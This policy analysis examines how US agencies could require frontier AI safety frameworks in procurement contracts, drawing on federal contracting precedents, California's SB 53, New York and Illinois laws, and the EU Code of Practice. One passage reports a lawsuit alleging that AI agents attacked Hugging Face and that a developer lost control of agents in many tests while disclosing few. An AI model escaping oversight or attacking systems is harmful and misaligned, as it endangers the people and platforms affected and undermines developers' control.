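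A sample of 26 is too small to give a reliable government-wide rate, but it shows that detailed content requirements, deadlines and financial penalties are not enough to make officials follow up. Liquidated damages are a particularly weak threat if nobody has collected the report that would reveal the shortfall.

A drafter can still borrow two features for companies that sell one product to many agencies. The first is the commercial plan, the preferred type under the FAR for commercial products and services. It covers the company's subcontracting generally, for both private and government customers. Once a contracting officer approves the plan, the government will not require another from the same company while it is in effect. The company files one yearly report for all the contracts the plan covers.

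The FAR also allows a master plan, which contains every required element except the goals. Once the plan is approved, the company can incorporate it into a contract and add that contract's goals. A framework clause could similarly require one company-wide framework and, for each purchase, a short schedule listing the model, its test results and the safeguards on the version the agency will use.

### Affirmative action programs until January 2025

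Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, barred employment discrimination by federal contractors and required affirmative action. Under the Labor Department's regulations, a supply or service contractor with at least 50 employees and a contract of at least $50,000 had to prepare a written program for each workplace within 120 days of starting the contract.

The program was mostly statistical. The contractor grouped similar jobs and compared the share of women and minorities in each group with their share of the qualified people it could recruit or promote. If women were 20 percent of a company's engineers but 35 percent of the available pool, the company would usually set a placement goal of 35 percent. The goal was not a quota, and missing it was not in itself a violation. The contractor also had to identify obstacles, plan steps to remove them, put an official in charge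 and audit its own progress.

Contractors updated the program every year but kept it in their own files. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), a Labor Department agency, asked for the program only when it selected a workplace for evaluation, and the contractor then had 30 days to submit it. OFCCP usually settled violations through an agreement to correct them, but the government could also seek back pay, cancel contracts or debar the company.

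GAO's 2016 review, *Equal Employment Opportunity*, found that OFCCP evaluated only about 2 percent of contractor workplaces a year. It also found that OFCCP's selection method did not ensure that it evaluated the workplaces most likely to be breaking the rules.

In fiscal year 2015, close to 85 percent of the workplaces selected for evaluation did not submit their program within the 30 days. Some of them probably had a program and were slow to send it, but a company that had kept its program up to date should usually have been able to produce it in that time. GAO recommended that OFCCP find a way to monitor programs regularly. From 2022, contractors had to certify each year in an online portal whether they had a program, although they still uploaded the document only when selected for evaluation.

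President Trump revoked the order on 21 January 2025, and contractors could stop preparing these programs after a 90-day transition. The revocation did not end their separate duties to write affirmative action programs for disabled people and protected veterans, because those duties come from acts of Congress.

### Which features went with results

| | Ethics code | Trafficking plan | Subcontracting plan | Affirmative action program |
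|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the government sees it | Usually only in an investigation | On request | Before award | When OFCCP selected the workplace |
| What an official can measure | Whether the contractor disclosed known crimes | Specific banned practices, such as recruitment fees | Dollars spent against each goal | Workforce shares against each goal |
| Routine report | None | Yearly certificate | Half-yearly or yearly figures | Yearly certificate from 2022 |
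| Main weakness | No filing or approval | Weak agency oversight | Poor follow-up after award | Very few evaluations |

None of the GAO reviews compared the four requirements directly, and GAO mostly measured paperwork and supervision. A contractor can file every report on time without changing how it behaves, so it is easier to tell which features got a plan read than which made it effective.

The best evidence on how plan requirements affect behaviour comes from affirmative action. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 private workplaces over roughly three decades. Measures that made someone responsible for results, such as a written plan with goals, a committee or dedicated staff, were associated with the broadest increases in the share of women and Black people in management. Diversity training was associated with the least improvement. The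 study was not an experiment, and companies that appoint such staff may differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that making a named person accountable for a stated goal works better than more training. The subcontracting plan and the affirmative action program both combined a responsible official with numerical goals. The ethics clause requires a senior person in charge but sets no numerical goals, and the five required subjects of the trafficking plan include neither a responsible official nor numerical goals.

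Receiving the plan before award also seems to help, because the contracting officer has the most bargaining power then. A company that wants the contract will quickly answer questions about a vague goal. After award, getting those answers means starting a dispute with a supplier whose product the agency already uses. GAO's subcontracting review also suggests that many contracting officers don't collect the reports. A framework clause should therefore require the agency and the company to agree on the framework's contents before award, and it should name the official who must read each later report.

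Simple yes-or-no duties are the easiest to enforce on a large scale. Most federal contractors must use E-Verify, an online system for checking whether employees may work in the United States. In November 2026, GSA and the Department of Homeland Security identified 1,579 contractors, with more than $50 billion in contracts, as potentially noncompliant and gave each 30 days to provide evidence, according to the National Law Review's *E-Verify Enforcement Initiative* (2026). An agency could enforce a publication-only condition the same way, but the condition would still have the weakness already described.

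### Where a frontier framework differs

The most encouraging difference is that far fewer companies are involved. OFCCP had to choose which of tens of thousands of workplaces to review, while METR counted only twelve developers with published frameworks in 2025. A small team of specialists could probably read every framework in full each year, so the government would not need to rely on samples or unchecked certificates.

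A small market also makes debarment, the heaviest sanction, a weaker threat. An agency can replace a debarred cleaning company because there are many others, but if it debars one of the few frontier developers, it may lose the best model for an important job, and the developer knows this. The agency can more credibly threaten smaller penalties, such as rejecting a report, withholding a payment, or refusing to move to a new model until the developer delivers the missing evidence.

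Measuring what a model can do is a harder problem. Accountants know how to count subcontracting dollars, and disputes are usually only about whether the company tried hard enough. AI researchers have no comparably settled way to measure whether a model could help a novice build a weapon. A number in a framework can therefore look as objective as a subcontracting goal even though it depends heavily on who ran the test and how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities. Numerical thresholds are still useful, but the contract needs to specify the test as well as the score.

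Liquidated damages can also make up for a missed subcontracting goal more easily than for a catastrophe. The small business that lost the work may get the next contract. If a developer releases a model without the promised safeguards and someone uses it to attack a power grid, damages would come too late to prevent the harm. This is another reason to bar delivery of a model that passes a threshold until its safeguards are in place.

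Company-wide requirements have precedent, though a developer might object to them when an agency is buying only one model. A commercial subcontracting plan covers private sales, and affirmative action programs covered employees who never worked on a federal contract. These precedents don't support unlimited demands, however. Subcontracting plans rest on a statute, and affirmative action programs rested on an executive order that lasted nearly 60 years. A contracting officer who wrote a company-wide duty into a single solicitation would have much weaker authority.

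The source of authority also affects how long a requirement lasts. A president revoked the affirmative action order with one signature, but the parallel duties that Congress had enacted survived. The FAR overhaul adds another risk for clauses that neither a statute nor an executive order requires. Under the proposed rules that Wiley Rein describes, the FAR Council would periodically ask the public whether to let those clauses expire.

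The September proposals would require each clause's instructions to specify whether it applies to commercial purchases, and an agency would generally need a deviation to add a clause that doesn't, the National Law Review reports. If the council adopts that rule, a framework clause whose instructions don't cover commercial services would be left out of most purchases of frontier models.

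## California's SB 53 as a source of requirements

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the easiest text for a federal drafter to copy because the largest suppliers already have to follow it. It passed both houses by wide margins, and the governor signed it on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The framework duties are in section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code. The quotations here come from the unofficial full text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

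### Which developers and risks the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. Only a "large frontier developer" must have a framework, meaning one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

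SB 53's revenue test does not count spending. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors and spent most of it on a frontier model, but sold very little last year, would not need a framework. Anthropic's federal proposal would cover that laboratory because it also counts research spending. SB 53 would also not cover an integrator that adapts someone else's model for an agency, unless the integrator used enough computing power to meet the law's threshold. An agency that wants frameworks for those models can't rely on California's definition of who must write one.

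The framework has to address "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
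- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The cyber item should worry a federal buyer most. An attack that destroys $2 billion worth of federal systems probably falls outside the definition if a criminal directs the model step by step, because the attack has human oversight. An AI agent that copied every federal employee's personnel files without human oversight would meet that part of the definition, but the government might struggle to show $1 billion in property damage. A developer could leave both scenarios out of its framework and still comply with SB 53.

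The definition also excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the military used a model to plan its own cyber operations, the developer's framework wouldn't have to cover the harm those operations might cause. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies if the model escapes its operators' control during a lawful mission, because the risk then comes partly from the mission and partly from the model. A federal contract should settle this by stating that the framework covers the agency's intended uses.

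SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. A contract that required more than SB 53 does would not create such a conflict, because the developer could satisfy both. A contract that barred the developer from publishing anything about a classified model probably would conflict, and the public would then lose the report that SB 53 requires. A drafter should therefore limit any secrecy term to the details that need protection.

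### What the framework must describe

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* is mostly right to describe the law as a set of disclosure and transparency obligations. But a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so whatever it promises there becomes legally binding. The law is much less demanding about what the promises should be, since the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters.

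| Matter | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|
| Using national, international and industry standards | Which standards, and how closely to follow them |
| Defining and assessing capability thresholds | Where each threshold lies and how to test for it |
| Applying safeguards based on those assessments | Which safeguards, and how strong |
| Reviewing assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Whether to go ahead if the safeguards fall short |
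| Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Who they are, what they can see and how often they test |
| Updating the framework | What prompts an update, and which changes to a model are substantial |
| Securing unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs) | What kind of attacker to defend against |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | How to monitor for them and what to do |
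| Internal governance | Who is responsible and what authority they have |
| Managing risk from the developer's own use of its models | How often to assess that use, and what limits to set |

SB 53's list of topics that a framework must cover is better than the lists that OpenAI and Anthropic proposed for federal law. It includes thresholds, which neither company's list expressly requires, and it covers models that a developer uses internally before release.

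But none of the ten items obliges a developer to stop if it finds its safeguards inadequate. The developer has to review them as part of the decision to release a model, but it could still release the model unless it had promised not to in its own framework. The governance item also doesn't require the developer to name a responsible executive, although evidence from affirmative action suggests that making someone responsible for results matters.

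The security item's phrase "unreleased model weights" is ambiguous, and a drafter shouldn't copy it. It most naturally means weights the developer hasn't published, including those of a model that customers use through the developer's servers. But a developer could argue that it covers only the weights of models not yet on the market. Agencies mainly use models already on the market, so their contracts should refer to all weights the developer has not made public.

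### Whether a nearly empty answer would pass

A framework could probably satisfy SB 53 on thresholds with a single sentence, such as "A model reaches our threshold when our safety team concludes that it could cause catastrophic harm." That sentence describes how the company defines the threshold (by potential harm) and how it assesses whether a model has reached it (by staff judgement). The law doesn't require a test, a score, an example of dangerous behaviour or a separate threshold for each risk.

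A framework that said the company used no thresholds would be harder to defend. The company might argue that the law refers to thresholds "used by" the developer and that it had none, but the next item on the list concerns safeguards based on the results of threshold assessments, which makes little sense if there are no thresholds. The law also defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and it would be hard to call a refusal to set thresholds a protocol. California's attorney general could use the same definition against a framework with one vague line under each of the ten headings, but that case would be weaker because the law sets no minimum level of detail.

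The wording on third-party assessment is weaker still. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to "using" third parties, and "We consult outside experts when we consider it useful" does that. Even "we do not use outside assessors" might be enough, although the attorney general might argue that a developer cannot describe "using" third parties if it never uses any. No court appears to have decided the point. When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but the extent could be zero. A contract meant to secure an outside test should require one directly.

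The duty to comply also gives developers a reason to be vague. A company that promises outside biologists will test every model breaks the law if it skips a test, while a competitor that promises to "consider external input where appropriate" can skip every test without an obvious breach. A federal clause that copied SB 53's wording would also favour the second company, unless it required a minimum level of detail from everyone.

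### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't need anyone's approval for the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

A developer could therefore raise its cyber threshold on 1 March, release a model under the weaker rule on 3 March and publish the change on 31 March. The law doesn't clearly settle which version of the framework applied on 3 March. The attorney general could argue that the old version did, because the law requires the developer to comply with the framework it publishes. The developer would reply that the law allows 30 days so that publication can follow the change.

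If Anthropic's promise to pause had been in a binding framework, SB 53 would still have let the company drop the promise, provided it explained why within a month. The explanation is useful to an agency, but the agency may already be using the new model when it arrives. A contract could require notice before a change takes effect and, for models supplied to the government, keep the old framework in force until the contracting officer responds.

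### Reports and redactions

All frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. The basic report includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps their framework required. They can put all of this in a model card.

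These reports are useful to a federal buyer because they connect a company-wide framework to a particular model, but they may contain little evidence. A developer could summarize an assessment as "We tested the model for biological risk and it did not reach our threshold" without disclosing how hard the testers tried or how close the model came. An agency that needs those details should ask for the assessment itself.

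The law also does not count access to a model as "deployment" if it is given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. An agency that pilots an unreleased model mainly to evaluate it might therefore receive the model without a transparency report.

A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 expressly allows California to forward incident reports and certain employees' reports to the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. A federal agency should therefore ask the developer for copies rather than count on receiving them from the state.

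Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. In a contract, the government is a customer with its own confidentiality rules, so it can reasonably ask to see the unredacted version, at least on the developer's premises.

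The law's definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report within 15 days, is also narrow. Theft of a frontier model's weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could steal the weights of a model that a federal agency relies on, and the theft alone would not trigger a report. (If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, and the state can accept equivalent federal reporting rules.)

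### False statements and penalties

SB 53 forbids every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their framework. The law makes an exception only if the developer both spoke in good faith and made a statement that was reasonable given what it knew. An executive who sincerely believed that every test had been run, but never asked the testing team, might not meet the second condition.

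The exception covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its framework has no equivalent defence in the text, even if the breach was an honest mistake. The ban also does not cover a weak framework that its developer describes accurately.

Civil penalties under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether releasing one model after skipping four promised tests would be one violation or four. A contract can avoid that dispute by attaching a consequence to each missing item.

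SB 53's penalty section applies only to large developers. Smaller developers must publish transparency reports and avoid false statements, but SB 53 itself sets no fine if they don't. Other state laws might provide a remedy, because SB 53 preserves existing ones.

### The first year of SB 53

Anthropic responded to the law by keeping its compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy. That may be sensible when the law makes promises binding, since a company can keep its more ambitious aims in a document the law doesn't enforce.

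California prepared to enforce its new AI laws before SB 53 took effect. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (November 2025) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

Bonta's first major case against a frontier developer over catastrophic safety failures seems to rest on laws older than SB 53. He sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. The complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), alleges that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed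 only 27.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims for public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The other press accounts describe the same claims, and none mentions one under SB 53. The complaint could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

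The older law has much smaller fines. Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, so it would take 400 violations to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But he is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. He also doesn't have to show a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The attackers reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face, which is serious but far below that scale.

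As of December 2026, it appears that no penalty has been imposed under SB 53's own enforcement section and that no ruling has addressed whether a framework was detailed enough. The law's first official reports, on safety incidents and employees' disclosures, are due from January 2027. They will contain only anonymised totals, so they may not help an agency judge a particular supplier. California's Department of Technology must start recommending updates to the law's definitions by January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

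### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same ten matters, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same $500 million revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively set a national compliance standard, because developers will offer their models in all three. That is broadly true of the topics a framework must cover, but the laws differ in ways that matter for contract wording.

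| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the framework must do | Describe how the developer "approaches" each matter | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter | Same as California |
| Summaries of risk assessments for each model | Any format | Any format | Machine-readable format |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
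| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's law was less like California's before it was amended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 and an agreed amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced a test based on computing power with the revenue test and lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

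The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* retains the words "in detail", which are its most useful difference from SB 53 for a federal drafter. A developer must describe in detail how it "handles" thresholds, a verb that suggests a working practice rather than a general attitude. A one-sentence threshold would probably pass in California but would be much harder to defend in New York. A detailed account of an absurdly high threshold would still comply, because New York doesn't regulate where the threshold lies.

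New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, with power to make rules. The office may consider extra reporting requirements and could require developers to send it their frameworks. Neither California nor Illinois gives an agency comparable power over reporting. A drafter who borrows New York's wording should copy it into the contract rather than cite the law, so that a later state rule doesn't change the federal requirement unless the federal agency decides to change it.

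Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further on verification than on content. It repeats California's "describes how" wording almost exactly, so an auditor could confirm that a developer followed its framework even if that framework was very weak. The Act's machine-readable summaries are worth borrowing because an agency could load several models' test results into a single table to compare them, if the contract also specified which fields developers must fill in.

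## The EU Code of Practice as a source of requirements

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives a federal drafter more to borrow than the state laws do. Unlike SB 53, the Code requires measurable thresholds and bars a developer from going ahead with a model unless the developer has found the risks acceptable. The relevant part is the Safety and Security chapter, which is about 40 pages long.

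### Legal status and signatories

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code is a voluntary way to show that they have done so, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Developers can also show compliance in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) caution in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

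The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only five to 15 companies. But they warned, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Contract drafters who borrow from the chapter should therefore probably not use the Act's threshold.

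The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent would be $600 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

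The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that its first information requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler adds that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. As of early December, no one appears to have been fined for breaking the systemic-risk rules.

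In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some of the 21 may never need the Safety and Security chapter, because it applies only to the most advanced models. xAI signed only that chapter. Companies that don't sign don't get the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

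Meta is the most prominent company to refuse. Euronews (2025) reported that its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act. Nvidia and DeepSeek were not on the Commission's list of signatories either. Most of the likely federal suppliers have accepted the chapter, but a drafter can't assume that all of them follow it.

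### From framework to model report

A developer must first write a framework that defines risk tiers, which are the Code's version of capability thresholds, justifies them, and outlines the safeguards each tier would require. The framework must also estimate when one of the developer's models will exceed the highest tier that any of them has reached so far. An agency could use that estimate in its planning, for example by avoiding a five-year contract if the product's successor will probably need restricted access.

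The framework must describe who is responsible for managing risk. The Code presumes that a large developer has divided responsibility properly if it meets several conditions, including that the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or product development. SB 53's governance item has no comparable condition. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for this measure that a drafter could adapt.

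Before release, the developer must identify the systemic risks that the model poses. Four are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or senior decision-makers

The developer also has to look for other risks, such as those to democratic processes. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity.

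The Code's testing rules would be useful in a contract that sets a threshold score, because a developer can stay below any score by testing badly. Testers must work at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the relevant attackers would. They should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods.

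The developer then compares the results with its tiers and adds a safety margin, because the tests may have underestimated the model. The developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it decides they are. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment.

Safeguards against misuse must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. For security, the developer must specify which attackers it intends to keep out, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. Samwald and colleagues compare such a group to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The developer also has to plan for any other attackers it expects, but a federal contract should name hostile states because a foreign intelligence service can spend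 far more than that.

The Code resolves the ambiguity in SB 53's phrase "unreleased model weights" by requiring protections until the developer makes the weights available for download or deletes them. It exempts any model that is less capable than one the public can already download. That exemption would suit a federal buyer less well if the developer had trained the model further on sensitive government data.

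Finally, the developer explains its decision to the AI Office in a model report. The report must contain a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and all relevant test results. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A reviewer can use the samples to see whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it refused.

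### Updates, incidents and deadlines

After release, the developer monitors the model and, at least once a year, assesses whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework. The developer makes both judgments under the Code, whereas Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the government judge adequacy. Each new version of the framework needs a changelog explaining what changed and why.

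| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Approve the framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk criteria, and at least two weeks before release |
| Give the AI Office the framework or an update | Five business days after approval |
| Give the AI Office the model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith and receives an interim report |
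| Update the model report | At least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |
| Assess the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to think it is failing |
| Report serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days |
| Report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Five days |
| Report a death | Ten days |
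| Report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| Send a final incident report | 60 days after resolving the incident, with an update every four weeks until then |

The deadlines for reporting an incident start when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Theft of weights must be reported even if nobody is hurt, unlike under SB 53. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would probably have had to be reported within five days.

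Under the Code, if a deliberate change to a model undermines the case for its safety, the developer must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. SB 53 also requires a report by the time a developer releases a substantially modified model, but a large developer only has to summarise its risk assessments in that report. The Code's rule would suit an agency whose supplier regularly replaces the model behind a product.

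"Release" in these rules means release on the EU market. A version built only for a US agency might never reach that market, so a contract should count deadlines from delivery to the agency instead. A developer may also never have to file a report on a model it uses only internally. SB 53 is stronger here because it requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

### The rule on external evaluators

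SB 53 lets a developer report that it used no outside evaluators. The Code requires the developer's own staff to test the model for systemic risks and, with two exceptions, requires independent evaluators to test it too. The independent evaluators must have expertise in the relevant risk and can't depend on the developer financially.

One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible differences) or create materially different ways for harm to occur. A developer could rarely use this exception for a new flagship, because it usually sells the flagship as more capable than the last one. The exception is looser for smaller models, because the reference can be a model that was on the market before July 2025 and never went through the Code's full assessment.

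The other exception applies if the developer searched early but could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then treat the lack of outside testing as an added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A minimal search might still qualify, because the Code doesn't specify how much the developer must pay or how widely it must advertise. In a contract, the government could reserve the right to choose an evaluator if the search fails.

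In either case, the model report must justify the absence of outside testing. If outside evaluators did take part, the report must explain why the developer chose them and include any available reports from them, subject to confidentiality. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on how to judge evaluators.

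After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules of conduct, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### What the public sees and what the AI Office sees

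The AI Office receives the full framework and model report. The public gets summaries, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The public version of a model report needs only a high-level account of the results and safeguards, so it could leave out the test samples and most of the justification. SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish the framework itself.

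A developer may redact the model report it sends to the AI Office if national security laws require it. The Code has no matching exception for the framework. A US agency that shares classified threat information with a developer should therefore make sure the developer keeps it in a document separate from the framework.

### What a developer would have to write about cyberattacks

A developer could probably satisfy SB 53 by defining its cyber threshold in one vague sentence, but the Code would require at least one measurable tier for cyberattacks, defined by what a model can do, that the developer's model hasn't yet reached. A METR template, which the Code doesn't prescribe, bases its sample tier on whether a model can carry out cyberattacks autonomously.

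Suppose a developer tests its model on ten simulated networks that resemble those of power companies. The framework and model report might contain these entries:

| Required content | Document | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tier and justification | Framework | The model breaks into three of the ten networks without human help. At that rate, a small criminal group could do what now takes a skilled team |
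| Safeguards at that tier | Framework | Access for vetted users only, filters for attack requests and stronger protection of the weights |
| Forecast | Framework | A 60 percent chance of reaching the tier within nine months, based on the last three models |
| Risk scenario | Model report | Criminals use the model to find software flaws and attack several power companies at once |
| Test method and result | Model report | The model broke into one network with its refusals removed, and a team of professionals broke into six |
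| Safety margin | Model report | Two networks count as reaching the tier, because the testers may have missed some of the model's abilities |
| What would undo the decision | Model report | The model gains access to new hacking tools |

A company that only has to describe its approach can leave out all of these entries. A reviewer who has them could ask why the tier is three networks instead of two, or repeat the test.

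The Code's definition of cyber risk is also broader than SB 53's. It covers attacks that people carry out with a model's help, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It would probably cover both the criminal's attack on federal systems and the theft of personnel files, which might fall outside SB 53.

A developer could still set its only cyber tier at the ability to shut down a national power grid. But it would have to explain why every model below that level poses an acceptable risk, and the AI Office could challenge the explanation.

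### Objections to borrowing from the Code

The most serious objection is that developers keep so much discretion. They choose their own tiers and safeguards, and much of what they do only has to be "appropriate". The chapter defines that word as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which limits their discretion only a little. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. The study appeared in December 2025, four months after the EU duties began to apply, so the Code had evidently not ended vague drafting by then.

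The AI Office has since started to limit this discretion. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that in July 2026 the office told signatories they could rely on competitor comparisons only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof. This should carry some weight, because signatories have agreed to read the chapter in line with AI Office guidance. Without waiting to see how well it works, a federal drafter can keep the Code's requirement that tiers be measurable, replace "appropriate" with a specific duty where possible, and ban competitor comparisons for models supplied to the government.

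A US agency also can't see the version of the documents that the AI Office receives, because EU law requires the AI Office to keep it confidential. But nothing in the chapter stops a developer from giving its own framework and model report to a customer. A contract could require the developer to send the agency both documents whenever it sends them to the AI Office. Sharing outside evaluators' reports may require their consent, which the developer could obtain when it hires them.

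A model report takes a lot of work, and Meta's complaint that the Code goes too far partly reflects this. But for signatories with models on the EU market, most of that work comes from a duty they already have. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had explained how its safety work lines up with the Code. METR (2025) has drafted an example framework that combines the Code's requirements with SB 53's, which suggests that one document could serve several governments. The Code also allows smaller companies to write less detailed model reports, and any developer can cover several closely related models in one report. The extra work would fall mainly on suppliers outside the Code, and a federal contract could give them more time.

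Depending on a foreign regulator would be a problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. The experts who led the drafting had wanted 100 in its AI safety unit. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a new panel of 60 independent scientists who support enforcement. Even so, a US agency shouldn't treat the filing of a framework in Brussels as evidence that anyone there has approved it.

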